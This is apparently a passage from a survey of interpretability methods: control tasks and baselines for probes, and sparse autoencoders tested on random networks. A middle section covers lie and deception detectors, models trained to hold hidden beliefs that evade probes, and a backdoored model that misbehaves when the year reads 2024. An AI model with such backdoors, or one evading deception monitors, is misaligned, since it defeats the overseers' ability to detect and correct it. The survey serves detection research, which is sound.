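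BERT might differ from the raw sentence in how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommended studying ease of extraction but did not define it. The recommendation weakens their case against limiting the probe's capacity, since such a limit is one rough way to measure ease of extraction.

They also objected to the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A lookup table with no trained parameters solves such a task as well as anything can. People memorise words when they learn a language, so Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising. Hewitt and Liang had reported that the one-hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" in a company's name as a plural, perhaps because the probe itself combined the "-s" with other clues. They took this as a sign that less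 selective probes can misrepresent the network, whereas Pimentel and colleagues thought that a more powerful probe would make such errors less often.

Instead of random labels, they proposed a control function, which keeps the real labels and removes information from the vectors. They replaced each BERT vector with a fixed embedding of the word, which removed the context, and measured how much the loss rose. For English parts of speech, the loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with the fixed embedding, so context reduced it by 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT had the lower loss in only five of eleven languages. In theory its loss can never be higher, so the other six results must reflect probes that failed to extract everything from limited data. Ease of extraction therefore affected the results even with the strongest probes they could train.

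*Conditional probing* (2021) addresses a related problem by comparing two probes that both receive the baseline. One also receives the network's vector, and the other receives zeros in its place. The difference in their performance estimates what the vector adds to the baseline.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that has learned the task. They wrote the probe's expected loss as

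H(T) − I(T; R) + KL,

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best ones possible with that vector. A low loss can therefore reflect a lot of information in the vector, a probe that has learned to use it well, or both. But KL is never negative, so a probe cannot reach a low loss on new data unless the information is there, as Pimentel and colleagues had said.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent criteria for choosing a probe. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion, and the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They considered this agreement high because rankings by accuracy and by loss correlated about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, repeats that the criteria are almost equivalent in practice,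 but correlations this low are poor evidence for it.

A linear probe's success also doesn't guarantee that the network learned to represent the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from enough random features. They simulated this by passing pairs of numbers through fixed random functions and then through an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. Trained and untrained networks did differ in how much of the variation in their vectors the two numbers accounted for. The share was 99% in a network trained to make the numbers easy to read, but only about 20% in the untrained one.

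### Measuring description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction without choosing a probe size by hand. They imagine that Alice has a set of word vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. A label predicted with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one predicted with probability 1/32 takes five. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

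In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the full price of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the amount each time, until Bob has all the labels. The total is

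t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(batch i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first batch and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i batches. The total is small when the probe learns the task from few examples. Their alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly and removes unneeded units during training.

Voita and Titov ran both codes on ELMo, with the real tags and with Hewitt and Liang's random ones. They used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has low selectivity. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

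| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to send. The variational code also shows that this was because the random labels required a larger probe. After pruning, the probe for random labels had 214 and 137 units in its hidden layers, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

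Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings. Accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one with eight of them, while the code was shorter for the real task with all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

However, layer 1 is better by code length, since the real tags have a shorter code there, while layer 2 is better by selectivity. Both results fit Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that words are easier to identify from layer 1, which would help a probe learn both real and random labels. A short code shows that a probe can learn the tags easily from a layer, but not whether the probe relied on word identity.

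Researchers still use description length. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes earlier work in which variational codes were much longer than necessary and online codes gave tighter estimates. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed closely, and suggested that the variational codes in the earlier work might have been long because of the particular variational method it used.

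### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could learn random labels, because the network had never been trained on them. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) found a problem with this reasoning when it tested three probing methods on GPT-2. Two were ordinary probes, one linear and one with hidden layers. The third was prompting, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains extra vectors placed before the sentence so that the model itself outputs the right label.

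| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random GPT-2 | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% | 19.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.6% | 45.7% | 24.4 |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% | 40.8 |

Judged by selectivity, prompting seems to be the method that learns most by itself. Li and colleagues had just found the opposite by predicting the real tags from a GPT-2 with random weights. Prompting scored 13.1%, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the probe with hidden layers scored 47.9%.

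The two results can both be right because control accuracy depends on the network's vectors as well as the probe. Replacing the network's weights lowered control accuracy for all three methods. Code length also varied with the vectors in Voita and Titov's experiment, where the same kind of probe needed 302 kilobits for the random labels on ELMo's embeddings and 717 on layer 2. To memorise a label for each word, a probe has to tell the words apart, and some vectors make that easier than others.

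Selectivity is still a reasonable way to compare two ordinary probes on the same layer, because both take the same vectors as input. It is less reliable for comparing layers or networks, where it can rise simply because words have become harder to identify.

### Controls fitted to the suspected shortcut

Hewitt and Liang's control targets one shortcut, recognising the word, and is still used for properties of words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies it to the Pythia language models and extends it to probes that predict a number, such as how common a word is. Belinkov noted that it is less clear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences, where a label doesn't belong to a single word.

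Many studies instead shuffle the labels over whole items, which is a much weaker test of memorisation. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border. With shuffled answers, accuracy was close to 0.5 for every model, so BERT's selectivity of 0.34 is about the same as its accuracy of 0.856 minus chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a random answer from A to D and treats above-chance accuracy as a sign that the probe has too much capacity. But it scores probes on questions left out of training, and more capacity wouldn't help a probe predict random answers to those. Such shuffles are still useful for catching leaks between training and test data.

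Testing a probe on examples left out of its training data can rule out memorisation without random labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trained probes to read off how many times a letter occurs in a word, then tested them on words and tokens that never appeared in training. The probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, which memorisation cannot explain. However, a probe might compute part of the count itself from a vector that encodes the spelling, and the language models often failed to use the count in their answers.

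Probes can also rely on shortcuts that don't involve memorising, such as the format of a question. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When the experimenters removed the parts of the activations that they could predict from the source of the question, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. Random labels would not have exposed this problem, because the format of a question is correlated with its real label. However, if each type of reasoning came from a different source, removing what the source predicts would also remove any genuine trace of the reasoning, and the data could not show whether the probe had detected format or reasoning.

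Some studies therefore combine several controls. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, and requires both a random-label task and a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the sets of questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with others trained on shuffled labels, on activations randomly compressed to 64 numbers, and on short letter sequences from the text. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, trains wider and wider probes on real and shuffled labels to see whether extra capacity helps only with the real ones.

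Probes on sequences can often use position as a shortcut, because some labels are more frequent early on and others later. *Refit the Probe* (2026) controls for this by giving each sequence all the labels of another sequence, in order, which keeps the label frequencies at each position the same. On one task, probes trained on these reassigned labels scored between 0.498 and 0.502, close to the 0.5 that position alone allows, while probes trained on the real labels were almost perfect.

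Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls for an activation's position in a chain of thought, the steps a language model writes before its answer. They patched the activation at each token of a chain into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They trained linear probes to predict these labels for 25 reasoning tasks and two models. Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating an activation's position.

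Their origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, so position plays the role that word type plays in Hewitt and Liang's design. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer depend on which question an activation came from. The scores are AUROC averaged over the 25 tasks. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5.

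| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that probes can partly recover an activation's position, but using the success rate at each position raises their accuracy only a little above chance, so position explains little of the accuracy on real labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas report positive selectivity against the within-position control for all 50 combinations of task and model. The weakest case, Qwen on questions about causes, hardly counts as a success. The probe scored 0.524, and part of its 0.042 selectivity comes from the control probe scoring below 0.5.

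The within-position control also does not rule out question difficulty as a shortcut. More activations recover the answer on easy questions than on hard ones, so a probe that could identify easy questions would beat this control even if it could not distinguish activations that recover the answer from those that fail within a single chain. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this.

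## Probes tested on random networks and on the raw input

Random labels test how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers test whether training put the information a probe finds into the network by keeping the real labels and running the same probe on an untrained network, or on simple features of the text such as its length. Probes on untrained networks do well enough that high accuracy alone is weak evidence that the network learned the information in training.

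### Why random layers keep information

Suppose a linear probe reads a property from an input vector x by computing ux, where u is the probe's list of weights. A random layer turns x into h = Wx, where W is a square matrix of random numbers. Such a matrix almost certainly has an inverse, so a new probe with weights uW⁻¹ gives exactly the same answer from h:

(uW⁻¹)h = uW⁻¹Wx = ux.

Real layers also apply functions such as ReLU, which discard part of the input, but a wide layer usually keeps enough information for a probe to use. In transformers, skip connections carry each token's vector past the random layers. Any layer that combines words mixes information about neighbouring words into each word's vector, even when its weights are random.

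In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues built ten probing tasks for whole sentences. One of their networks was an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word and updates its activations as it goes. They left one copy untrained and trained another to translate English into French. Both copies received word vectors already trained on large amounts of text, so only the layers above those vectors were random in the untrained copy. They also probed the average of a sentence's word vectors, which discards word order.

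| Task (accuracy, %) | Most common answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | LSTM trained to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Have two neighbouring words swapped places? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Has another word replaced a noun or verb? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

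Training the LSTM barely improved the probe's accuracy on tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can usually predict it from an average of the word vectors. Averaging is useless for detecting swapped words because it ignores word order, but a probe on the untrained LSTM still reached 70.6%, since an LSTM with random weights produces different activations for different word orders.

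The last row is stranger because the untrained LSTM did as well as the trained one, even though the replacement words appeared at random positions and were about as common next to their neighbours as the original words. Conneau and colleagues could not fully explain this. Without the untrained LSTM for comparison, a score of 73.2% would have looked like good evidence that learning to translate teaches a network which words make sense together.

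*No Training Required* (2019) tested random encoders on the same tasks and found them most competitive on those where a probe mainly has to detect certain words, such as tense and number.

### The amount of probe data changes the result

Zhang and Bowman (2018) made the word vectors random too, in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it. Their simplest baseline gave each word its most common tag. The table shows the best score of each kind of network, in per cent, as they trained the probe on fewer labelled sentences.

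| Task | Share of probe data | Word's most common tag | Untrained LSTM | Two-way language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained LSTM was only about 3 points behind on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, the gaps grew to 15 and 22 points. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To check, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single vector, and these were more accurate on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. The trained networks therefore held less information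 about nearby words but still gave better tags, which is good evidence that they had learned something about grammar.

Whether a trained network outscores an untrained one can depend on the amount of probe data, so a comparison at one data size can be misleading. Some of the trained networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input sentence. With all the probe data, the untrained LSTM scored 93.8% on parts of speech and the best autoencoder scored 93.1%. With 1% of the data, the best autoencoder scored 84.2% and the untrained LSTM scored 79.5%.

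Untrained networks can also show differences between layers. Probes for parts of speech scored 93.7% on the first layer of the untrained LSTM and 90.5% on the second. Several earlier studies had found the same order in trained networks. At least part of that pattern therefore comes from the architecture, so the order alone does not show that training stores parts of speech in the lower layers.

### A test against many random copies

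The formal test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, with its p-value of (1 + k) / (B + 1), applies directly to probes. The score can be the probe's accuracy on examples left out of training. The researcher trains a new probe for each of the B randomised copies.

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. It would beat all B copies with probability 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The added 1s count the trained network itself. Without them, beating all 20 copies would give p = 0, which would wrongly imply that a false positive is impossible.

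The guarantee against false alarms holds for any number of random copies B, but a small B limits how low p can go. This matters when a researcher tests every layer, because each layer is another chance of a false alarm, as each voxel was for the salmon. Dividing the 0.05 threshold among 12 layers leaves about 0.0042 for each, and p can get that low only with at least 239 random copies. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p is 0.0099.

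The paper ran the test on three probing tasks with B = 100. One probe used the average of BERT's token vectors to predict whether a film review was positive. The experimenters repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of 1,000 sentences and evaluated it on the rest. The probe easily beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish trained BERT from BERT with random weights at any layer. This is probably because a random network still gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, so the average works rather like a list of the words in the review.

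BERT's advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers. With 1,000 sentences, chance can move a probe's accuracy by a point or two, so the experiment could have missed a small gain from training.

Another task was the part-of-speech experiment described earlier, in which only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

The remaining task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. Here the experimenters randomised the transformer blocks, the layers above the embeddings, and kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered it gradually, to about 0.38 at the last layer. Trained blocks did slightly better than random ones, and by the final layers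 the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random scores.

The gain is modest, and that last number measures how reliable it is. The number is large because the random copies scored almost the same as one another, so even a small improvement falls far outside their range. Most of the geographic information the probe recovered was already available before the first block.

### What each random network rules out

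The BERT and Pythia experiments used different null models. Randomising all of BERT tests whether the architecture and the text are enough to explain the score, while randomising only Pythia's blocks tests whether the trained embeddings are enough. A Pythia layer that scored no better than its randomised version could still contain geography that the model had learned in its embeddings. The result would show only that the blocks had added nothing a linear probe could use.

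*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other null models. Randomising a single block tests how much that block contributes. Testing a partly trained network can show whether the structure appears late in training. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activations have any relation to the labels. This is a weak requirement, since an untrained network would often meet it too.

Randomly rotating the activations is another option on the list. It doesn't help test a linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can undo a rotation just as it undid W above. It would make more sense for testing a claim about individual neurons, since a rotation mixes them together.

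If a probe does no better on a layer than on random copies of it, the layer may still contain the information, because the copies may contain it too. Parts of speech in BERT's outer layers are an example. The paper suggests adding a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the tokens, since random layers would then have less information to pass on.

Probes often do score much higher on trained networks than on random ones. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) probed random versions of two multilingual language models for grammatical properties of words. The random versions did better than always guessing the most common answer but scored far below the trained models. Barez and colleagues now recommend routinely comparing a probe with one trained on random representations.

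### Measuring what a layer adds to the input

Subtracting a probe's accuracy on the baseline from its accuracy on the network can be misleading. For example, a layer might discard everything a word's identity reveals about its part of speech and keep only whether an ambiguous word such as "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe would do worse on this layer than on plain word embeddings. The difference would be negative, even though the layer contains the part of the answer that the embeddings lack.

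*Conditional probing* avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. If R is the layer's vector and B is now the word's embedding, the usual comparison and the conditional one are

Perf(R) − Perf(B) and Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance and the square brackets join two vectors end to end. The layer no longer loses marks for information that the embedding already supplies.

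When performance is the probe's negative loss, the conditional difference estimates

H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

Here Y is the label, and H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in a chosen family V, such as all linear probes, can reach. Fixing the family also answers the argument by Pimentel and colleagues that BERT's vectors can never hold more information than the sentence, because a network can make information easier to use without adding any. Similarly, an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain text, but only the plain text is of much use to a reader without the key.

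Conditional probing is also relevant to the disagreement over ELMo's two upper layers. With ordinary subtraction, layer 1 had 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the embeddings, and layer 2 had 0.16. With conditional probing, they had 0.22 and 0.20. About half of layer 2's apparent disadvantage therefore came from losing information that the embeddings already had. Layer 1 was still slightly ahead, whereas selectivity had favoured layer 2.

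In RoBERTa, subtracting the baseline probe's score suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information missing from the embeddings lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

Conditional probing removes only the information that the chosen baseline contains. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the untrained LSTM's first layer scored 93.7%, compared with 90.2% for its random embeddings, because the layer had mixed in information from neighbouring words. Conditioning on the word's embedding would therefore probably show a gain for the untrained layer too. To attribute a gain to training, a researcher should also compute the conditional score for random networks.

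### Properties that the task never needed

Researchers often probe a network for a property because they think the property helps the network perform its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this reasoning on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 for training. A network trained on these pairs cannot use tense to tell the answers apart, because tense never varies. They made similar datasets in which every subject or every object was singular.

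Each network was compared with one trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence, where guessing would give 50%.

| Word vectors at the start | Training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Ordinary | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pretrained | Property held constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
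| Random | Ordinary | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Property held constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. Memorising words doesn't explain this, because no word carried the property in both the probe's training and test sentences. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, since it fell sharply when the vectors started out random. But it stayed above 50% even then, including in the networks that didn't need the property.

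Conneau and colleagues also found that a probe for tense scored 89.2% on an untrained LSTM and 86.7% on the same architecture trained on natural language inference. The 86.7% alone is therefore not evidence that learning to compare sentences taught the network about tense.

Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task for which they knew exactly what information the network needed. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and one string "followed" from the other if both began with the same letter. In half the strings, they inserted a c at a random place after the first letter. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the c while doing the main task just as well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep information they don't need.

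These experiments show that a probe gives nearly the same result whether or not the property was useful for the network's task. They do not show that networks fail to use tense when it would be useful. Finding out whether a network uses a property requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### When the labels follow something else

A probe can also succeed because its labels correlate with something other than the intended property. Conneau and colleagues found an example in a network they had trained to imitate the grammar-analysis program that labelled several of their tasks. The network scored 95.1% on whether the subject was singular or plural, although a manual check suggested that only about 88% of the labels were right. It had apparently learned the program's mistakes as well.

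This problem is hard to avoid for truth and deception, because researchers need examples in which they know what a model believes. Contrast-consistent search tries to do without labels. It pairs each question with the answer "Yes" and then with the answer "No", and looks for a probe whose outputs for the two versions are confident and add up to 1, because exactly one of the answers is true.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that arbitrary features also meet this condition. Let f(q) be 1 if a question mentions France and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs f(q) after "Yes" and 1 − f(q) after "No" is perfectly confident and consistent, but its output doesn't depend on which answer is true. In their experiments, this method and other unsupervised ones seemed to find whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.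 They expected later methods to have similar trouble, for example in separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it is playing.

Labelled examples can also contain shortcuts. Suppose researchers tell a model to be honest in half of the examples and deceptive in the other half. A probe could then get every label right by detecting the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight linear probes for truth, lies or deception on characters with false beliefs. It describes one dataset with this problem and another that avoids it. In the second, the instructions contain some information, and the model's response either repeats or contradicts it. The instructions are the same in both cases, so a probe can only get the label from the response.

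*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested existing deception probes on text that looks deceptive but isn't. In some examples, the user asked for sarcasm or "wrong answers only", or had the model play a medieval peasant who holds false beliefs. In others, the model translated someone else's deceptive line or recited it as an actor. The probes often flagged these responses as deception. They had apparently learned to respond to false statements or to the way a scene was framed, which often accompany deception in training data.

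In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) looked for the opposite error, lies that detectors miss. Cooney tested four detectors, two of them probes on activations, on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney used the trained models' written reasoning to confirm that they held these beliefs. When models were told to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse on the models with hidden beliefs.

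Only a detector that read the models' reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. It had an advantage because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. The probes' decline fits the suspicion that they partly detect an instruction to lie, but the two sets of models differ in other ways that could also explain the decline.

A probe can be useful even if it tracks the wrong feature. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a backdoor, which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and badly when it gave 2024. Researchers built a detector from the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The detector distinguished the two situations with an AUROC above 99%, though none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger.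 The researchers attributed this to the activations in the two situations being so far apart that many directions would separate them. The detector's success is therefore weak evidence that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous.

### Matching the control to the confound

Each control below tests for one particular alternative explanation of a probe's accuracy.

| What else could explain the accuracy | Control |
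|---|---|
| The probe memorised a label for each word | Random labels fixed per word |
| The architecture passes on what the text contains | The same network with all its weights random |
| The trained embeddings already hold the information | Trained embeddings with random layers above them |
| A known simpler feature, such as word identity, predicts the label | Conditional probing with that feature as the baseline |
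| Sentence length or word counts give the answer away | A classifier that sees only those features |
| The network retains the property without needing it | A network trained on data in which the property never varies |
| The labels repeat the errors of a program that the network imitates | Labels checked by people |
| The instructions reveal whether the model will lie | The same instructions with truthful and untruthful responses |
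| The probe detects falsehood or role-play instead of deception | Sarcasm, acting and translation labelled as honest |
| Another prominent feature goes together with truth | Test examples in which that feature and truth vary independently |

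## Sparse autoencoders compared with random versions of themselves

Hewitt and Liang tested probes with random labels, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn without labels. Researchers instead train an SAE on the activations of a random network, or fix part of the SAE at random values and train the rest. Both kinds of SAE score well on several of the metrics researchers use to evaluate SAEs.

### How an SAE works

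For an activation vector x, an SAE's encoder computes the activations of the latents,

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),

and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = b_dec + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ.

Here zⱼ is the activation of latent j, and dⱼ is its decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and the decoder determines what it contributes. In the original design f is a ReLU, and training minimises

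‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most activations to zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k largest activations for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

According to the superposition hypothesis, which motivates SAEs, a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions because each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once. If so, x is a sparse sum of feature directions, and an SAE might recover them as its decoder vectors. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores.

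### Four common scores

Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖².

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always returning the average vector.

For the automated interpretability score, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. A second model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 if half of the new passages activate it. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the second model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

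Sparse probing tests whether single latents correspond to known concepts, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story. The researcher picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on that latent alone. Some versions use the five latents with the largest differences.

Causal editing tests whether changing a few latents changes one fact without changing others. In the RAVEL benchmark, the researcher copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and decodes the result back into the network. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5.

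### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before any training. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was similar but kept the trained token embeddings.

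They also built a noise control that kept all the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector every time it occurred. No description of the text should predict activations in this network.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, using Llama 3.1 70B both to write the descriptions and to apply them. The noise control scored near chance. The trained and random versions all scored far above it, and their results overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. The trained and random versions were also closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the noise control.

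These results held when the team trained SAEs on ten times as much data and when they varied the dictionary size. On the one-billion-parameter model, they also tried an SAE with a dictionary only twice as wide as the layer and four active latents per token. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its automated interpretability scores were about the same.

The noise control scored poorly despite using trained weights, while networks with random weights scored well. Every version that scored well gave each word a consistent vector, which seems to be most of what a latent needs for a good score.

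### How widely a latent's activity spreads

Many latents respond to a single token, wherever it occurs. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated a latent most strongly and computed the share of its total activation that fell on each token. The entropy of these shares is zero if the latent responds to only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens.

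In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. For example, one latent in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, training equipment or Asics shoes. A latent in a re-randomised model responded to "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". By contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

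High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, since latents in the noise control had consistently high entropy but made no sense. Entropy is useful in combination with the description score. In random models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the less accurately its description tended to predict its activity. Some latents in trained models responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, but a single average over all latents hides this difference.

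### Earlier comparisons with random networks

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had already tried a random control on a one-layer language model. They shuffled the entries within each of its weight matrices and trained an SAE on the result. According to the paper's appendix, the random network's latents had the higher median automated score, although Heap and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which automated scores clearly separated trained from random. Many of the random network's latents responded to only one token, even when weakly active, which made them easy to describe. Among the other latents, those from the trained network scored higher.

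The trained network received higher human ratings, partly because of the rating scale. Up to 3 of its 14 points depended on whether a latent had a sensible effect on the next word, and a network with random weights has no such effects. The team could not come up with interpretations that made much sense for the random network's other latents.

Bricken and colleagues also tested these effects automatically by giving a language model the description of what activates a latent and asking which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5 (chance) for the random one. This test gives better evidence about the network than a description of the inputs does, because the SAE learns only from the activations, not from how later weights use them.

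Heap and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from chess games with trained transformers than with random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because a concept such as "serendipitous" is rare and closely tied to a particular word, so a latent that detects the word looks meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't have to be rare or correspond to a single token.

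### Why random networks look sparse

Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that the input is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of features, D holds their directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same sparse features are present, but they have new directions, WD, for an SAE to find. This resembles the argument for why probes work on random layers.

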